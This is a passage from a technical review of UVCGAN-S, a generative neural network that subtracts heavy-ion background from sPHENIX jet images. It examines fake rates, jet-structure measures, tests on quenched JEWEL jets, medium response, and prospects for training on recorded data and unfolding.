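Halving the background error would reduce the total error in a real measurement by less than half, because the detector's own errors remain. For a 20 GeV jet, the earlier figures were errors of 23% from the detector and 35% from the background. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, giving a total of 42%. Halving the background error would reduce the total by just under a third, to 29%.

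The results may also vary between training runs, because training a network involves random choices. In the July lecture, Go says the team trained each of its earlier simulation networks five times with different random seeds. For UVCGAN-S, the paper suggests repeating the training to estimate the uncertainty, but doesn't report how much the results above would change.

### Lost jets and fake jets

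Background subtraction can also lose a real jet or leave a patch of background that looks like one. Go and colleagues measured these two errors with the efficiency and the fake rate:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{real jets with a match}}{\text{all real jets}}, \qquad \text{fake rate} = \frac{\text{subtracted jets without a match}}{\text{all subtracted jets}}.$$

Two jets match if the distance between their axes is within 0.75 R, which is 0.15 for R = 0.2 and 0.375 for R = 0.5. Position errors are typically below 0.1, so a real jet without a match has almost certainly been lost rather than displaced. For example, if a 14 GeV jet lies on a patch with 14 GeV less background than average, the area method removes it entirely.

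The fake rate of 84% for wide jets near 14 GeV means that about five out of six jets found by the older methods were only background. If there are 1,000 real jets, the older methods, with an efficiency of 74%, find 740 of them. Those 740 are only 16% of the jets they find, so the total is 740 / 0.16 = 4,625, and about 3,900 are fake. The network finds 920 of the real jets, which are 94% of its total of 979, so 59 are fake.

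The example is approximate because the older methods' efficiency was "under 74%", and changing their fake rate by one percentage point changes the number of fakes by about 300. The paper also plots the fake rate against the jet's real momentum, although a fake jet doesn't have one. The plot presumably uses the momentum after subtraction, so the two rates would describe slightly different groups of jets.

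A few of the fakes may also be HIJING's minijets, because the scoring counts only PYTHIA jets as real.

### Fake rates in ordinary collisions

The fake rate depends on how many real jets there are to find. Every test image contains a hard scattering, but most real central collisions don't. Suppose there were 100 real jets near 14 GeV instead of 1,000, with the same background and the same number of fakes. The network would find 92 real jets and 59 fakes, a fake rate of 39%. The older methods would find 74 real jets and about 3,900 fakes, a fake rate of 98%. The network would still be much better, but a physicist could no longer treat nearly all of its jets as genuine.

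The number of fakes could also change. It might rise because the network never trained on a combined image without a jet, or fall if some of the fakes in the test were pieces of the hard jet that the network had misplaced. Running the network on background images with no jet added and counting the jets it returns would test this directly.

Experiments can also avoid part of the problem by selecting events with a clear sign of a hard scattering, such as an energetic photon. The test images are more like these events than like an ordinary central collision.

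### Different figures in different versions

The paper's first version and Go's talks give other figures for R = 0.5. The last column repeats the calculation above for each set.

| Source | Jet momentum | Efficiency, older methods → network | Fake rate, older methods → network | Fakes per 1,000 real jets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised paper | Near 14 GeV | Under 74% → about 92% | 84% → 6% | 3,900 → 59 |
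| First version | Near 20 GeV | Under 90% → 97% | 16% → 3% | 170 → 30 |
| Go's talks | Not given | 88% → 99% | 13% → 1% | 130 → 10 |

The first version by Go and colleagues and the revised one probably differ mainly in the momentum. With a standard deviation of 7 GeV, the background in a given circle is about ten times as likely to be at least 14 GeV above average as at least 20 GeV above, which raises the fake rate at 14 GeV. The fake rate also rises if the test images contain fewer real jets at 14 GeV than at 20 GeV, which is plausible because the team simulated only scatterings above 30 GeV.

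The talks are harder to reconcile with the paper. The July 2026 lecture gives the same figures that Go (2025) had presented in *Advancing Jet Physics in Heavy Ion Collisions with Generative AI*, a seminar at Brookhaven on 18 November 2025, three weeks after the first version of the paper. A higher jet momentum could explain why the network does better in the talks than in the first version. But the older methods should then have a higher efficiency too, and 88% is no clear improvement on "under 90%". Neither talk explains the difference.

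The revised paper also gives inconsistent figures for R = 0.2. In the main text, all methods have an efficiency of about 99.5%, and the network reduces the fake rate at low momentum from about 2% to 0.6%. In the appendix, every method has an efficiency above 99.7% and a fake rate below 0.4% at all momenta. The appendix has the same wording in both versions of the paper, so the team may have updated only the main text. Both sets of figures show that narrow jets are easy for all three methods.

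### Six measures of a jet's structure

The team also tested whether the network preserves the pattern of energy inside the jet, using jets with R = 0.4 and a real momentum of 20–30 GeV. They compared the network only with ICS, since the area method doesn't determine which towers contain the background.

Two of the six measures come from Soft Drop, a procedure that looks for the first substantial split in a jet. It divides the jet into two branches and calculates the weaker branch's share of their combined momentum:

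$$z = \frac{\min(p_{T,1}, p_{T,2})}{p_{T,1}+p_{T,2}}.$$

If the share is 10% or less, the procedure discards the weaker branch and divides the stronger one in the same way. It stops at the first split with a share above 10%. That share is the groomed momentum fraction, z_g, and the distance between the two branches is the groomed radius, r_g. Soft Drop can also use a threshold that changes with the distance between the branches, but Go and colleagues used a fixed one.

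The other four measures use the whole jet. Girth is the average distance of the jet's momentum from its axis:

$$g = \frac{1}{p_{T,\text{jet}}}\sum_i p_{T,i}\,\Delta R_i,$$

where the sum covers all the towers in the jet. Mass comes from adding up the towers' energies and momenta. If the towers are close together and each has negligible mass, then approximately

$$m^2 = \sum_{i<j} p_{T,i}\,p_{T,j}\,\Delta R_{ij}^2,$$

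so a jet has more mass if its energy is spread out. The leading fraction, z_leading, is the strongest tower's share of the jet's momentum. The last measure, ξ, is the logarithm of the jet's momentum divided by a tower's momentum. Each tower has its own value, and weak towers have large ones.

For example, a 25 GeV jet might have three towers in a line. The strongest has 16 GeV. A 6 GeV tower is 0.2 away on one side, and a 3 GeV tower is 0.3 away on the other.

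| Measure | Value for the example jet |
|---|---|
| Groomed momentum fraction, z_g | 0.12 |
| Groomed radius, r_g | 0.35 |
| Girth, g | 0.09 |
| Mass, m | 3.6 GeV |
| Leading fraction, z_leading | 0.64 |
| ξ | 0.4, 1.4 and 2.1 |

Soft Drop first separates the 3 GeV tower from the other two. Its share is 3/25, or 12%, so the procedure stops there.

Now suppose a method subtracts 1 GeV too much from this tower, an error of 4% in the jet's momentum. The tower's share falls to 2/24, or about 8%, so Soft Drop discards it and goes on to the split between the 16 and 6 GeV towers. The groomed fraction rises from 0.12 to 0.27, and the groomed radius falls from 0.35 to 0.2.

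If 1 GeV of background remains 0.35 from the strongest tower, at right angles to the line, the jet's mass rises from 3.6 to 4.0 GeV and its girth from 0.09 to 0.10. Both change by more than 10%, while the momentum changes by only 4%.

ICS showed both kinds of distortion. It left too few jets with a low z_g, and it made the distributions of mass and girth too broad. The shortage of low-z_g jets probably arises because ICS, with the team's settings, subtracts from weak towers first and can remove a jet's weaker branch along with the background. The broadening is consistent with leftover background in some places and missing jet energy in others.

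The network's distributions were closer to the real ones than ICS's were for all six measures. The team also compared individual jets by subtracting each jet's real value from its value after background removal. For all six measures, these differences varied less and averaged closer to zero with the network than with ICS, so the network also preserved more of the structure of individual jets.

Go and colleagues say this "conclusively demonstrates" that their method preserves structure far better than the conventional one. The evidence is strong for the jets they tested, but it covers only one jet radius, one momentum range and one set of ICS settings. They don't give structure results for R = 0.5 or for jets near 14 GeV, where the background is hardest to remove.

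The values of z_leading and ξ are also not directly comparable with those from measurements that use tracks, because two particles in the same tower count as one here.

### The missing comparison with supervised networks

Brookhaven National Laboratory says in its announcement only that the network is more effective than conventional methods, and the tests support this. The paper's abstract goes further, saying that the network "overcomes the limitations of supervised methods". That claim is about what the network needs for training and what it returns. The team did not test whether the network is more accurate than a supervised one.

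The reason given in the first version of the paper is that existing supervised networks remove the background and correct for the detector in one step, while UVCGAN-S only removes the background. Suppose a jet's particles carry 30 GeV, of which the calorimeters register 22 GeV. A perfect supervised network would return 30 GeV, and a perfect UVCGAN-S would return 22 GeV. If both are scored against 22 GeV, the supervised network's result will look 36% too high.

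This is a good reason not to compare the published networks as they are, but the team could still train the splitter as a supervised network, using only its identity loss. Some earlier networks also didn't correct for detector effects. Haake and Loizides trained theirs only to remove background, and DeepSub's simulation didn't include a detector.

Without a direct comparison, the best available evidence is how much each network improved on the area method:

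| Network | Collisions | Jet radius | Spread of momentum errors compared with the area method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haake and Loizides | Lead, LHC | 0.4 | 55% smaller |
| Stewart and Putschke, all inputs | Gold, RHIC | 0.4 | About 46% smaller |
| UVCGAN-S | Gold, RHIC | 0.5 | Up to about 50% smaller |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods. For example, Haake and Loizides used a simpler background, while the HIJING events for UVCGAN-S included flow and a full detector simulation. But the results provide no evidence that UVCGAN-S measures the momentum of ordinary jets more accurately than a supervised network would. Its clearer advantage over these two networks is that it returns an image, from which physicists can calculate all six measures of structure.

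DeepSub also returns an image, but its developers tested it on jets of at least 100 GeV, well above the 14–50 GeV range used here. Comparing the methods on ordinary PYTHIA jets would also be a poor test of the bias that supervised training can cause, because a supervised network trained on the same kind of jets would perform at its best. A comparison on jets that neither network had trained on would be more informative.

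## Testing the method on jets altered by the plasma

All the results so far are for jets that never crossed a plasma. Physicists want to know how quenched jets differ from these, but a network trained only on ordinary jets could hide part of the difference by making quenched jets look ordinary. Stewart and Putschke found this kind of bias in supervised networks. Go and colleagues therefore tested their trained network on simulated quenched jets, and it reproduced the altered structure well. But the simulation left out the plasma particles that a jet sets in motion. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, those particles caused most of a supervised network's error.

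### The test with JEWEL

The quenched jets came from JEWEL 2.3.0, which also supplied DeepSub's training jets. JEWEL takes jets from PYTHIA and simulates how they pass through the plasma, where their partons lose energy by colliding with plasma particles and radiating extra gluons. Go and colleagues ran it with its default settings for the most central 10% of collisions. They passed the jets through the full sPHENIX detector simulation, added them to HIJING backgrounds, and gave the combined images to the network without retraining it.

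The scoring was the same as before, with the JEWEL jet alone as the correct answer. The network therefore has to return the jet as altered by the plasma, without restoring the energy the jet lost.

| Measure | Result for JEWEL jets |
|---|---|
| Position | Average error and spread very similar to those for PYTHIA jets |
| Spread of momentum errors | "Excellent", according to Go and colleagues |
| Average momentum | Better than the older methods or comparable to them |
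| Efficiency and fake rate | Much better than the older methods, especially for wide jets |
| Six measures of structure | Closer to the truth than ICS, for R = 0.4 and 20–30 GeV |

The average momentum is the least impressive of these results, but it matters a lot because a shift of even 1 GeV can greatly change the jet count. "Comparable" might mean that all three methods are nearly right, or that the network loses some of its advantage on quenched jets. Go and colleagues plot the averages but don't discuss their size. In the November 2025 seminar, Go listed measuring and correcting the remaining errors, for both ordinary and quenched jets, as future work.

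The results for jet structure are stronger. The true JEWEL and PYTHIA distributions differ markedly, and the network's output followed the JEWEL distributions for all six measures. A network that made every jet resemble its training jets would have produced distributions close to PYTHIA's instead.

A smaller bias towards the training jets would be harder to detect. Suppose the average girth is 0.10 for ordinary jets and 0.14 for quenched ones, and the network returns 0.135 for the quenched jets. That is less than 4% too low, which looks like good closure, but the network has removed an eighth of the change that physicists want to measure. Reporting the errors as a share of the difference between JEWEL and PYTHIA would be a useful extra test.

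The paper also gives the structure results for JEWEL only as distributions, without the jet-by-jet comparison that it includes for PYTHIA.

### Is the subtraction "emergent"?

Go and colleagues conclude that background subtraction is an "emergent property" of their method. They mean that the network separates jets from background whatever the jets look like, instead of reproducing the average features of its training jets. Shuhang Li, a co-author (not the Li of Li and colleagues), writes in the slides that the network "learns the background, not the jet". If so, anything that doesn't look like background ends up in the jet image, including structure absent from the training data. Li infers that the method adds very little bias to measurements of how strongly the plasma acts on a jet.

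This is plausible for the energetic parts of a jet. A 10 GeV tower stands out against an average background of 0.7 GeV, whether or not the plasma has changed the jet around it. The network had also trained on nearly a million background images from the same simulation that produced the backgrounds in the JEWEL test, so only the jets were unfamiliar.

But "emergent" is too strong a word for an ability that the training rewards directly. Two of the losses compare the splitter's output with a known jet and a known background, and a discriminator checks that the extracted jets look like PYTHIA jets. Training therefore pushes the network to learn what PYTHIA jets look like. The JEWEL test shows that this ability carries over to one other kind of jet.

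The training jets should matter most in faint towers, where the image doesn't clearly show whether the energy came from the jet. In the earlier example, 1 GeV in such a tower came from the jet in only 30% of similar images, so a network that minimises absolute errors left it out of the jet. If quenching spreads jets out so that the 1 GeV comes from the jet in 60% of cases, the network should include it, but a network trained on ordinary jets still leaves it out. The average jet energy removed by mistake then doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 GeV. The adversarial loss complicates this calculation, but it also compares the output with ordinary jets.

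Go and colleagues recognise that subtraction sometimes requires "in-painting", which means filling in structure that the background hides. They argue that their network is less biased than a supervised one because it uses the surrounding image. But the network learned from PYTHIA jets how a jet's faint towers relate to its bright ones, and the plasma can change that relationship. DeepSub, which is supervised, also uses the surrounding image, so this isn't a difference between supervised and unsupervised training.

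JEWEL is also only one model of quenching. *Isolating perturbative QCD splittings in heavy-ion collisions* (2023) compares it with the Hybrid model, which describes energy loss differently. The two predict different changes in the angles at which jets split, even with the plasma's response switched off in both. DeepSub's developers tested their network on a second quenching model. A similar test of UVCGAN-S would show whether its success depends on something particular to JEWEL, which builds on the same PYTHIA jets used in training.

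### Plasma that the jet sets in motion

A jet also changes the plasma. Its partons knock plasma particles out of place, and those particles can land in the detector near the jet. The jet pushes plasma forward and leaves a slightly depleted region behind it, called the diffusion wake. Physicists call these effects the medium response.

Suppose a plasma particle has 0.6 GeV and a passing jet gives it another 0.9 GeV in the same direction, so it reaches the detector with 1.5 GeV. A physicist who wants to know where the jet's lost energy went would want to keep the 0.9 GeV that came from the jet, although all 1.5 GeV could be called background because the particle came from the plasma.

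Which part counts as signal therefore depends on the definition of a jet. A theorist might define a jet as everything that descends from the original quark or gluon, but experiments cannot use this definition. According to *Medium response in JEWEL and its impact on jet shape observables* (2017), a particular hadron cannot be assigned to the jet or to the medium response even in a simulation, because the partons from both combine into hadrons together. Experiments instead measure all the energy that accompanies a jet beyond what the collision would have produced without it. By this definition, the 0.9 GeV is signal and the 0.6 GeV is background.

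JEWEL can keep the displaced particles, called recoils, or leave them out. Leaving them out was long the recommended setting for most jet measurements, but a jet's structure is sensitive to them. Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Zapp (2016), in *Medium Recoils and background subtraction in JEWEL*, found that keeping recoils significantly improved JEWEL's agreement with measured jet shapes. *Jetting Through The Primordial Universe* (2018) explains why recoils matter for mass and girth: energy loss narrows a jet's core, while the medium response broadens the jet, and the two effects partly cancel.

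Go and colleagues used the default setting, without recoils, so the quenched jets in their test lack one of the two competing effects on mass and girth, two of the six measures of structure. The team describes the JEWEL distributions as shifted and broadened compared with PYTHIA's. Displaced plasma can't be the reason, but extra gluon radiation may be. In the simulations of *Unveiling the jet angular broadening with photon-tagged jets in high-energy nuclear collisions* (2024), this radiation played a significant role in widening jets, and the medium response added slightly to the effect at large girth.

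### Why a supervised network removes too much

Li and colleagues measured how much the medium response matters for a supervised network. They simulated quenched jets with the Linear Boltzmann Transport model, which tracks both the displaced particles and the "holes" they leave in the plasma. They added a simple background of 1,538 pions averaging 0.57 GeV. This background contributes about 35 GeV to a jet with R = 0.4, almost the same as in the earlier example for gold collisions.

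The researchers gave the quenched jets to a network trained on ordinary PYTHIA jets, once with the medium response and once without it. The table shows the errors for jets of 20–140 GeV.

| Training jets | Test jets | Average error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | −0.5 GeV | 2.0 GeV |
| Ordinary | Quenched, without medium response | −1.7 GeV | 2.7 GeV |
| Ordinary | Quenched, with medium response | −7.1 GeV | 5.3 GeV |
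| Quenched | Quenched, with medium response | −0.4 GeV | 4.5 GeV |

These figures are from the first version of the paper, posted in December 2024. The table in the earlier section gives later figures, with −4.8 GeV in place of the −7.1 GeV error.

About three quarters of the error disappeared when Li and colleagues left out the medium response, the plasma particles displaced by the jet. The network subtracted these particles because they have low momentum, like most of the background, and its training data included no jets that contained them. Subtracting them also made the nuclear modification factor much too low.

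Training on quenched jets nearly eliminated the average error, but the retrained network's estimates were too high below 40 GeV. Because low-momentum jets are common, this inflated the nuclear modification factor at momenta up to about 60 GeV. Li and colleagues recommend training on realistic quenched jets, either alone or mixed with ordinary ones.

The older methods, the area method and constituent subtraction, also removed too much in this version of the test, by an average of 6.3 and 2.5 GeV respectively. This happened because displaced particles outside the jets raise the estimate of the average background density.

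The JEWEL test is comparable to the result without the medium response, in which a supervised network trained only on ordinary jets was wrong by just 1.7 GeV on average. That error is still enough to distort a count of jets, and Stewart and Putschke found large biases in a simulation that also lacked the medium response. But the small average error means that a supervised network might also have done fairly well on Go and colleagues' quenched jets. Their test leaves out the medium response, the case in which training on ordinary jets caused the largest errors.

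### Evidence from real collisions

STAR, another detector at RHIC, has measured jet energy moving outwards in gold collisions at the collision energy used in the Brookhaven simulations. In *Measurement of in-medium jet modification using direct photon+jet and π0+jet correlations* (2023), published in *Physical Review Letters* in June 2025, the STAR Collaboration counted jets opposite an energetic photon or neutral pion. It divided the number of jets per photon or pion in central gold collisions by the same number for proton collisions. This ratio would be 1 if the plasma had no effect.

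The collaboration measured jets with R = 0.2 and R = 0.5, using only charged particles. Fewer jets were missing at R = 0.5, so some of the energy that leaves a narrow jet stays inside a wider one. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *STAR Data Reveal 'Splash' of the Quark-Gluon Plasma* compares this to a bicycle that slows down as it rides through a puddle and splashes water sideways. An opening of about 30 degrees, roughly R = 0.5, was enough to recover much of a jet's initial energy.

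The energy at wide angles could come from displaced plasma, from gluons that the jet radiated, or from both. The STAR Collaboration compared its data with several models, only some of which included the plasma's response to the jet, and none described the measurements fully. The measurement therefore shows that the plasma spreads out a jet's energy, but it can't be used to determine how much of that energy the plasma carries.

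More direct evidence of the medium response comes from lead collisions at the LHC. In *Evidence of medium response to hard probes using correlations of Z bosons*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) studied collisions in which a parton recoils from a Z boson. The Z boson barely interacts with the plasma, so a depleted region on the boson's side is a sign of the wake behind the parton. The pattern of hadrons with 1–2 GeV differed significantly from that in proton collisions, which the collaboration calls the first evidence of the effect.

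The CMS Collaboration (2026) made a second measurement using pairs of jets at different separations in η, and concluded in *Observation of the jet diffusion wake using dijets in heavy ion collisions* that the wake is "firmly established". It added that separating changes in the jet from the medium response remains difficult. ATLAS had earlier searched for the wake opposite photons and found no significant evidence of it.

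### What UVCGAN-S might do with displaced plasma

Neither collection of images that UVCGAN-S trained on contained plasma displaced by a jet. The jet images came from proton collisions, and the background images came from a simulation in which no jet disturbs a plasma. The split–combine loss trained the network to account for all the energy in an image, so it would have to put the displaced particles into one of its two outputs.

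UVCGAN-S might do better than the network Li and colleagues tested, which received only summary measurements, such as the number of particles and the ten highest particle momenta. UVCGAN-S can detect a faint excess around a jet. However, none of its training examples contain such an excess from a quenched jet, and many contain a similar one caused by background fluctuations.

If the network assigned the displaced particles to the background, the error would be largest for wide jets, where the network otherwise has its greatest advantage. The measured momentum of jets with R = 0.5 would be too low, while that of jets with R = 0.2, which contain less displaced plasma, would change little. The difference STAR found between the two radii would shrink, and a physicist might wrongly conclude that the lost energy had gone farther out.

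The wake is another problem because the jet reduces the energy there. The network works with log(x + 0.1), so no tower in its jet image can go below −0.1 GeV. The network therefore can't show a deeper deficit as part of the jet, although an average over many collisions can show one.

Go and colleagues could test the network on displaced plasma by running JEWEL again with recoils. They would first have to subtract the momentum each recoil had before the jet hit it, because the HIJING background already includes that kind of energy. In the earlier example, they would add 0.9 GeV to the image instead of 1.5 GeV. A second test with the Hybrid model would be useful and probably harder. JEWEL's recoils don't interact with the plasma again, and they tend to be more energetic and closer to the jet than the particles in Hybrid's wake, which look more like background.

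## What it takes to use the method on real collisions

UVCGAN-S has so far trained only on simulated images, but its training doesn't require knowing which jet is in which collision. Go and colleagues therefore argue that the network could train on recorded data instead. It would then learn from the real detector's noise and the real background, and depend less on how well simulations reproduce them.

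### Two recipes for the training images

The paper contains two slightly different recipes. Both take the background from minimum-bias gold collisions, which an experiment records with almost no selection.

| Collection | Embedding recipe | Recorded-collision recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Jets alone | Proton collisions | Proton collisions or simulation |
| Background alone | Minimum-bias gold collisions | Minimum-bias gold collisions |
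| Combined | Jets from proton collisions added to minimum-bias gold collisions | Recorded gold collisions |

The embedding recipe copies the procedure the team used in simulation. Its main advantage is that the analyst knows both parts of every combined image, and so could keep some images out of training and use them to test the method on real jets and background with a known answer. The disadvantage is that none of the jets has crossed a plasma.

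In the other recipe, the combined images include quenched jets and the plasma they disturb, but nobody can score the network on them. Another problem is that sPHENIX recorded its gold collisions with a minimum-bias trigger, so the background and combined images would come from the same data. If one central collision in a thousand contains a jet above 20 GeV, only about 630 of 633,000 combined images would contain one. The correct jet image for nearly all the others would be almost empty, but the jet discriminator was trained only on images with jets and would reject it, which would push the network to add jets that aren't there.

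An analyst could avoid this by selecting gold collisions with a clear narrow jet, since few narrow jets are fake. But this selection would favour jets with a concentrated core, which the plasma has probably changed least.

The embedding recipe looks like the safer place to start. Both recipes use sums of a known jet and a known background for the splitter's identity loss. Using recorded gold collisions would change only the images for the split–combine loss, the combiner's identity loss and the discriminators.

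Go and colleagues propose one general check, testing the trained network on labelled simulations of quenched and unquenched jets. Unless a source is named, the more specific checks below are inferences from how the network trains.

### Impurities in the collections

Go and colleagues assume that minimum-bias events contain no high-momentum jets. This is nearly true, but less so at lower momentum. If one central collision in a thousand has a jet above 20 GeV, and the number of jets at a given momentum falls as the eighth power of that momentum, about one in 80 has a jet above 14 GeV. The network would learn to leave some of these jets in the background image, and the efficiency for weak jets would drop.

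Removing every background event that seems to contain a jet could do more harm. By the earlier estimate, one in every two or three central collisions has a background fluctuation that looks like a 14 GeV jet with R = 0.5. A cut at 14 GeV would discard a third to a half of the collection, including the events with the largest fluctuations. The network would then train without those fluctuations and would probably return more fake jets.

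A simulation could show whether any cut is necessary. The team could add PYTHIA jets to 1% of the background images, retrain the network, and see whether the efficiency changes. If it doesn't, the recorded events can be used without a cut.

The jet images wouldn't be pure either, because proton collisions have a small background of their own. In sPHENIX's *Measurement of the correlation between underlying event and jet production* (2026), this background is below about 0.6 GeV per unit area, compared with roughly 72 GeV in the earlier example for central gold collisions. It would add less than 0.5 GeV to a jet with R = 0.5, and the network would learn to count it as part of the jet. Much of this small effect should cancel when physicists compare gold collisions with proton collisions.

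Some events that trigger the detector aren't proton collisions with jets. Jiang (2025) describes two filters that sPHENIX uses to remove them. One requires a second jet on roughly the opposite side, with more than 30% of the leading jet's energy. The other requires, among other things, that the electromagnetic calorimeter contribute 10–90% of the jet's energy. The same filters could remove these events from the jet collection, and comparing networks trained on jets selected by each filter would show whether the choice of filter matters.

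### Detector conditions that differ between runs

The embedding recipe makes each combined image by adding two recordings, which may come from different years. Noise, calibration and the list of dead towers change over time. For example, sPHENIX studied the background in proton collisions using noise thresholds chosen for the 2024 proton run.

Suppose a tower worked during the proton run but was dead during the gold run. If a jet left 5 GeV in it, the combined image has 5 GeV there with no background. In a real gold collision, the same tower would read zero. The simplest remedy is to set such towers to zero in every image.

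Noise is harder to fix because the sum contains it twice. If the two recordings have independent random noise of the same size, the noise in the sum is about 41% larger than in either recording. The collision point also matters because the electromagnetic calorimeter is only about a metre from the beam. Moving that point 10 cm along the beam can shift a jet's energy by about 0.1 in η, the width of one tower. An analyst should therefore combine collisions that happened at nearly the same point, as sPHENIX already does when it embeds simulated jets.

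The team could check for remaining differences by training a separate network to tell embedded images from recorded gold collisions, using only patches far from any jet. If that network does better than guessing, the images differ in something other than their jets, and UVCGAN-S could learn from that difference too.

### Collisions without a jet

The splitter never trains on a combined image without a jet. The paper presents one of the identity losses as a safeguard for images with no signal, but that loss trains the combiner, which adds images, so it doesn't train the splitter to return an empty jet image.

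In simulation, running the splitter on pure background would measure how many fake jets it produces. In recorded data, physicists can estimate that number statistically from the angles between pairs of jets. Two jets from the same hard scattering usually lie on opposite sides of the beam, while accidental pairs occur at all angles.

sPHENIX's *Measurement of dijet momentum balance in Au+Au collisions* (2025) already uses this difference to subtract accidental pairs. The analysts determined how the number of accidental pairs varies with angle from pairs more than 0.8 apart in η, and used this to estimate how many were in the region where the real pairs lie. Repeating the procedure after UVCGAN-S would show whether the network leaves fewer accidental pairs than the older methods. Some of the remaining pairs would be real jets from separate scatterings, so the count is an upper limit on the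 fakes.

If the network does produce false jets, the likely remedy is to add empty images to the jet collection and background-only images to the combined collection, in realistic proportions.

### Jets that never crossed a plasma

Neither recipe provides examples of isolated quenched jets, so using recorded data wouldn't remove the possible bias on these jets. The simulations with displaced plasma discussed in the previous section are one way to look for that bias.

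Another option is to use sPHENIX's oxygen collisions. sPHENIX's *Jet production in Oxygen-Oxygen collisions at √sNN = 200 GeV* (2026) reports fewer jets than expected from proton collisions, with the largest reduction in central collisions. Park's *Hunting QGP across system-size landscape* (2026) gives a background of 2.5–3 GeV for a jet with R = 0.4 in central oxygen collisions, less than a tenth of the 36 GeV in the earlier gold example.

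Physicists could therefore subtract the small background from oxygen collisions, embed the remaining jets in gold collisions, and test whether UVCGAN-S recovers them. These real jets have probably lost some energy in a plasma, and their properties before embedding would be nearly known. The test would not be very demanding, because jets in central gold collisions should change much more than those in oxygen collisions.

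The network's background image can also be used to check the separation in gold collisions. If the separation is right, the background under jets should on average match the background elsewhere at the same η, apart from the effects of flow and displaced plasma. A larger excess of background under wide jets than under narrow ones could mean that the network is assigning energy from the jets' edges to the background.

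### Correcting the remaining errors

Even a well-trained network will leave some non-closure, the difference between its result and the known truth. Go and colleagues propose measuring this on labelled simulations and correcting for it. They call what remains the most meaningful measure of the method's systematic uncertainty, and say analysts should evaluate it separately for each quantity, since the momentum can be right when the mass is wrong.

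For example, suppose the network returns an average of 20.6 GeV for ordinary 20 GeV jets and 19.8 GeV for quenched ones, which is 3% too high and 1% too low. An analyst could divide each jet's measured momentum by 1.01, the average of the two ratios to the true value, and use 2% in either direction as the uncertainty. If the jet spectrum falls as the eighth power of momentum, a 2% shift changes the number of jets at a given momentum by about 15%.

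This procedure reintroduces simulation into a method designed to avoid it. With recorded data, the network could train without simulated jets, but the correction for quenched jets would still depend on programs such as JEWEL. For ordinary jets, the embedded recordings could replace the simulation. The uncertainty should also include errors that one set of simulations can't reveal, which could be estimated, for instance, by comparing several quenching models and several training runs.

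Physicists then have to correct for the momentum that the calorimeters miss. In proton collisions, sPHENIX does this partly with pairs in which a jet recoils against a photon. The two should have nearly equal transverse momentum, and the detector measures the photon more precisely. *Precise measurement of jet energy scale derived from in situ techniques* (sPHENIX, 2026) combines such pairs with events that contain several jets. According to Park, the calibration covers jets from 10 to 60 GeV.

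### Unfolding

The last step is unfolding, often with the iterative Bayesian method. A simulation gives p(m|t), the probability that a jet in true category t appears in measured category m. Starting from a guess x₀(t) for the true counts, the analyst repeatedly calculates

$$x_{n+1}(t) = \sum_m \frac{p(m\mid t)\,x_n(t)}{\sum_{t'} p(m\mid t')\,x_n(t')}\;x(m),$$

where x(m) is the measured count. The fraction is the share of jets in measured category m that would come from true category t if the current guess were right.

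Suppose there are 1,000 weak jets and 100 strong ones. The detector mistakes 10% of the weak jets for strong ones and 20% of the strong jets for weak ones, so it records 920 weak and 180 strong jets. Starting from these counts, the first step lowers the estimated number of strong jets from 180 to 148, and the second lowers it to 131. More steps bring the estimate closer to the true 100, but analysts stop early because later steps also amplify random variations in the data.

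This becomes impractical with many quantities, because each added quantity multiplies the number of categories. In *High-Dimensional Unfolding in Large Backgrounds*, a talk on a newer method, Takacs (2025) gives an example with eight quantities, each divided into ten ranges. The program tried to reserve 326 pebibytes of memory for it, more than all the data sPHENIX has recorded.

The newer method builds on OmniFold, which uses neural networks instead of categories. A network learns to distinguish measured jets from simulated ones, and its output gives each simulated jet a weight. Jets that are too rare in the simulation get larger weights. The program applies these weights to the true versions of the simulated jets and repeats the process until the simulated and measured samples agree.

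In *High-dimensional unfolding in large backgrounds*, Falcão and Takacs (2026) extended OmniFold to handle heavy-ion background, lost jets and fake jets. They tested it on simulated jets with up to 18 quantities at once and found that the extra quantities made the results considerably more accurate. In the talk, Takacs also showed that correcting each jet's momentum before unfolding made the results worse when many quantities were involved. Falcão and Takacs therefore propose calibrating and unfolding the jets together.

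Given this finding, an analyst could skip the separate correction for non-closure that Go and colleagues suggest, run both the recorded and the simulated events through UVCGAN-S, and let the unfolding correct its errors. UVCGAN-S would still help by leaving smaller errors to correct.

The jets in the talk's examples had at least 250 GeV, so the background was a much smaller problem than it is for the 14–50 GeV jets at RHIC. Both the simulation and the stand-in for real data used ordinary, unquenched jets. If quenched jets have different errors, unfolding can still leave a bias, as Stewart and Putschke found.

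### Lessons from an earlier adversarial network

The comparison of a diffusion model with a generative adversarial network (GAN) in Go's July lecture comes from the 2024 study by Torbunov and colleagues. They tried three loss functions and several ways of stabilising the GAN's training, but still judged its images too poor to use. The GAN was least accurate for rare, large energy deposits, and its results varied considerably between training runs that differed only in random seed. The diffusion model was much more stable, although it also became inaccurate at the highest energies in less central collisions. Longer training reduced that error.

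UVCGAN-S has an easier task because its input already contains the fluctuations, so these results are weak evidence of how well it subtracts background. The GAN also followed DCGAN, an older design from 2015.

Two concerns do carry over. The first is that a network trains on few examples of rare background fluctuations, which matter because they are the ones that look like jets. The team could check this by sorting its existing test images by how far the background under each jet is from the average. If the errors grow quickly for the most extreme images, the network hasn't learned the rare cases well. The second is the variation between seeds, which is a reason to repeat the training of UVCGAN-S.

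Torbunov and colleagues suggested using the diffusion model to turn millions of simulated backgrounds into billions, so that physicists could embed jets in them. Li (2025) proposes the same use in *Generative AI for Jet Analysis and Detector Simulation*. But a model trained on HIJING reproduces HIJING's errors, and sPHENIX now has billions of real backgrounds from gold collisions.

### The state of sPHENIX's data and results

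sPHENIX took its last data on 6 February 2026. According to Go (2026), in *Jets at sPHENIX*, it collected 300 of the 450 petabytes that RHIC's experiments recorded over 25 years. The gold data amount to 6.6 inverse nanobarns, a unit that gives the number of collisions when multiplied by their cross-section. With a cross-section of about 7 barns, that is roughly 46 billion gold collisions, including about 4.6 billion in the most central 10%. UVCGAN-S trained on fewer than a million background images, so the amount of data isn't an obstacle. sPHENIX also recorded proton collisions in both 2024 and the final 2025–26 run, which gives analysts some choice in matching detector conditions.

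In August 2026, Park listed eight sPHENIX jet and photon analyses. The two final ones measure pairs of jets and isolated photons in proton collisions. The six preliminary ones include a count of jets up to 70 GeV in proton collisions, which Go says used only 15% of the data, and a measurement of background fluctuations in gold collisions. That measurement could help physicists judge how realistic the HIJING images are.

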